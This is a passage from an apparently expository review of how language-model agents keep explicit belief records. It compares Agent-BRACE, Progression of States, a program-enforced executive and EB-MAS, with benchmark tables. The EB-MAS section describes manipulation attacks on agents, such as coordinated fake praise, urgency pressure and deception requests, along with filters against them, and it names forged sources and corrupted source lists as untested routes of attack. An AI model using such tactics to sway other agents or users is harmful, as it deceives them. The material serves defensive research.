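| One model trained to act from the full history | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| With only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 |
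| With a belief model that receives no reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 56.7 |

The separate record helped on average but not in Cooking, and it made the games longer (35.0 steps compared with 29.8). The record stayed almost the same length, while the full history grew with every step. The drop in the third row suggests that degrees of confidence helped the action model.

The labels were not reliable credences, though. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, but this is still worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, although they describe the beliefs as well calibrated. The conversion may partly explain the poor score, because it treats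 "unknown" as a probability of about zero, which gives true claims with that label about the largest possible penalty.

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also have a language model write the record, but a checker reviews each update before the agent uses it. Their system, Progression of States, lists objects, their conditions and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence level for each condition and relation. It also lists what the agent still has to learn or do. The checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the evidence doesn't support.

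The system also watches for what Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, in which an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. The cause may be a wrong belief, but an agent can also get stuck by repeating a useless action or collecting irrelevant information. Over the last few steps, the system calculates

health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

for each of the two kinds of unfinished business, and uses the lower result. *P* is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the situation repeats. Suppose nothing has come off the list, four of the last five steps achieved nothing, and *R* is 0.5. Health is then 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. When it falls below a set level, the system works out whether the agent is standing still, going in circles or drifting, and restricts its next action accordingly. An agent that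 is going in circles, for example, may not repeat the step that closes the loop.

Luo and colleagues compared their system with five alternatives on two sets of practical tasks and two of diagnosis. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Version | ALFWorld (household tasks) | LOCA-Bench (long tasks) | RCA-100 (software failures) | ClinDiag (medical cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
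| Full history | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| Best alternative on each test | 72.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| Progression of States | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Without the consistency check | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| Without trap detection and recovery | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

It also came first on all four tests with two other models, though its lead on ALFWorld was only 1.5 points with GLM-5.3, which already did very well there. On ALFWorld, removing either safeguard left the system barely ahead of the best alternative, so writing the beliefs down wasn't enough to produce the large gain. On RCA-100, the system used 1.8 million tokens per case, about five times as many as the agent with the full history, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

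### Commitments that a program enforces

A record can hold intentions as well as beliefs. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) puts an ordinary program, the executive, in charge of both. The language model can only propose goals, hypotheses and actions in a fixed format. Before testing a hypothesis, the system logs a prediction, and the executive accepts the hypothesis only if the prediction matches what happens. The model's report that it has finished has no effect until the executive detects that the goal condition holds.

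The executive also stores the current plan and supplies it to the part of the system that acts, so the plan can't get lost in a long context. To test whether this prevents goal drift, Arjmandi removed the stored plan. At each step, the executive still worked out what plan the full system would have made. The agent's rate of departing from that plan rose from 0 to 1, while its rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at 0.

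The result is limited evidence because it comes from one game, and only two of the three runs without the stored plan produced a measurement. In those runs, the agent could still see its goals but never saw the plan it was supposedly abandoning. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that an agent follows a plan when it receives one. It doesn't show that the agents that drifted while running the stock fund would have kept to their goal with a stored plan.

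No version of the system completed a level in 52 runs, and neither did the language model on its own. Keeping to a plan helps little if the plan doesn't work, so BDI agents also need rules for reconsidering it. The executive rejected about three theories per 400 actions because their predictions failed, but it never found one that solved a level. However, it used only 38% as many tokens as the language model on its own.

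### A filter on belief updates

Li and colleagues designed the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) for groups of agents that may try to manipulate each other. Suppose an agent is shopping for a watch, and ten accounts praise the same one. If one seller controls all ten accounts, their praise is only one piece of evidence.

EB-MAS stores beliefs in a graph. Each belief has a strength, an uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating for the reliability of its source, and a score for how vulnerable it is to manipulation. A language model reads each incoming message and proposes a change. A program then traces the evidence to its original sources and limits the size of the change to

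*B* = η *Q* (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* measures pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η is a constant. With η = 1 and *u* = 0.25, good evidence without pressure (*Q* = 0.8, *r* = 0) can change the belief's strength by up to 0.6. Poor evidence with a lot of pressure (*Q* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5) can change it by only 0.075. The program can also reject a change or hold it until someone verifies it.

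One part of this formula is questionable because it makes the system learn less from new evidence when it is more uncertain about a claim. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the same evidence changes a credence more when it is near 50% than when it is close to 0% or 100%.

Li and colleagues have tested a prototype of the design. Their paper also includes simulations, but these only play out processes that the researchers assumed. In one test of the prototype, an image-reading model received 1,013 requests that invited deception. Without a filter, it replied unsafely to 67.9% of them. EB-MAS reduced this to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. Using a language model as the filter reduced it further, to 3.7%, but wrongly blocked 25.1% of harmless cases.

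That experiment mainly tested single replies. Another looked at beliefs that build up over four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Unsafe updates saved, out of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that judges sources | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without two of its checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

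The two checks look for sources with a common origin and for a belief that has grown stronger than its total evidence justifies. Without them, EB-MAS did no better than no defence. The attacks in this experiment included the two tricks that the checks are designed to catch, so the perfect score doesn't show how the system would handle unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues have not yet tested it against forged sources or a corrupted list of sources, which an attacker who knew about the filter would probably try first.

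### When the record and the network disagree

An auditor who reads an agent's record learns little if the agent acts on something else. The Belief-State Engine and Agent-BRACE reduce this risk by hiding the earlier history from the model that acts, but that model still has the beliefs stored in its weights. It may also fail to act on a record it has read. In the strategic games described earlier, putting a model's belief in the prompt didn't reliably improve its play.

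This problem is at least easier to study in a written record than in activations. An experimenter can change an entry from "the hotel is in the north" to "the hotel is in the south" and see whether the booking changes. Switching off the database and fixing the tiger's credence at 50% were crude versions of this test, and behaviour followed the record in both. Changing one entry at a time would be more informative, because a model could rely on some entries and ignore others.

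A record can also be wrong because a language model wrote it. Luo and colleagues warn that an update can inherit the agent's false assumptions and hallucinations. Their checker runs on the same language model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes. If Gemma had kept a record during its conversation about chakras, it might well have listed their spiritual power as "confirmed". A record with sources would at least have shown that the only evidence was the conversation.

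The Belief-State Engine and Arjmandi's executive avoid this by leaving updates to code. But code can only check what its designers anticipated. If the probabilities in *T* and *Z* are wrong, the engine will follow Bayes' rule exactly and still reach the wrong credences.

### What won't fit in a record

An exact list of credences quickly becomes too long. Six computers that may or may not be vulnerable have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Agent-BRACE avoids this by labelling each claim separately, but separate labels don't capture how claims depend on each other. If a key is in either the chest or the drawer, "the key is in the chest" and "the key is in the drawer" might both be labelled "possible". The labels don't show that finding the key in the chest rules out the drawer, so the belief model has to work that out.

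Someone also has to choose what the record should cover. Singh and colleagues specified five kinds of information for their text games, including the agent's location, possessions and progress. Without this structure and the initial training that taught it, the average success rate fell from 79.3% to 69.3%. Limited-memory models handle names, dates and places well, but it is much less clear how to store an argument or a skill in a database. EB-MAS can add new kinds of belief as it runs, but relies on a language model to propose them.

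A hotel booking fits easily into a record because the area, dates and price are most of what matters. It is much harder to list everything that bears on whether a contract is fair or a user is upset. The network will still use what it has learned about these things, whether or not it is in the record.
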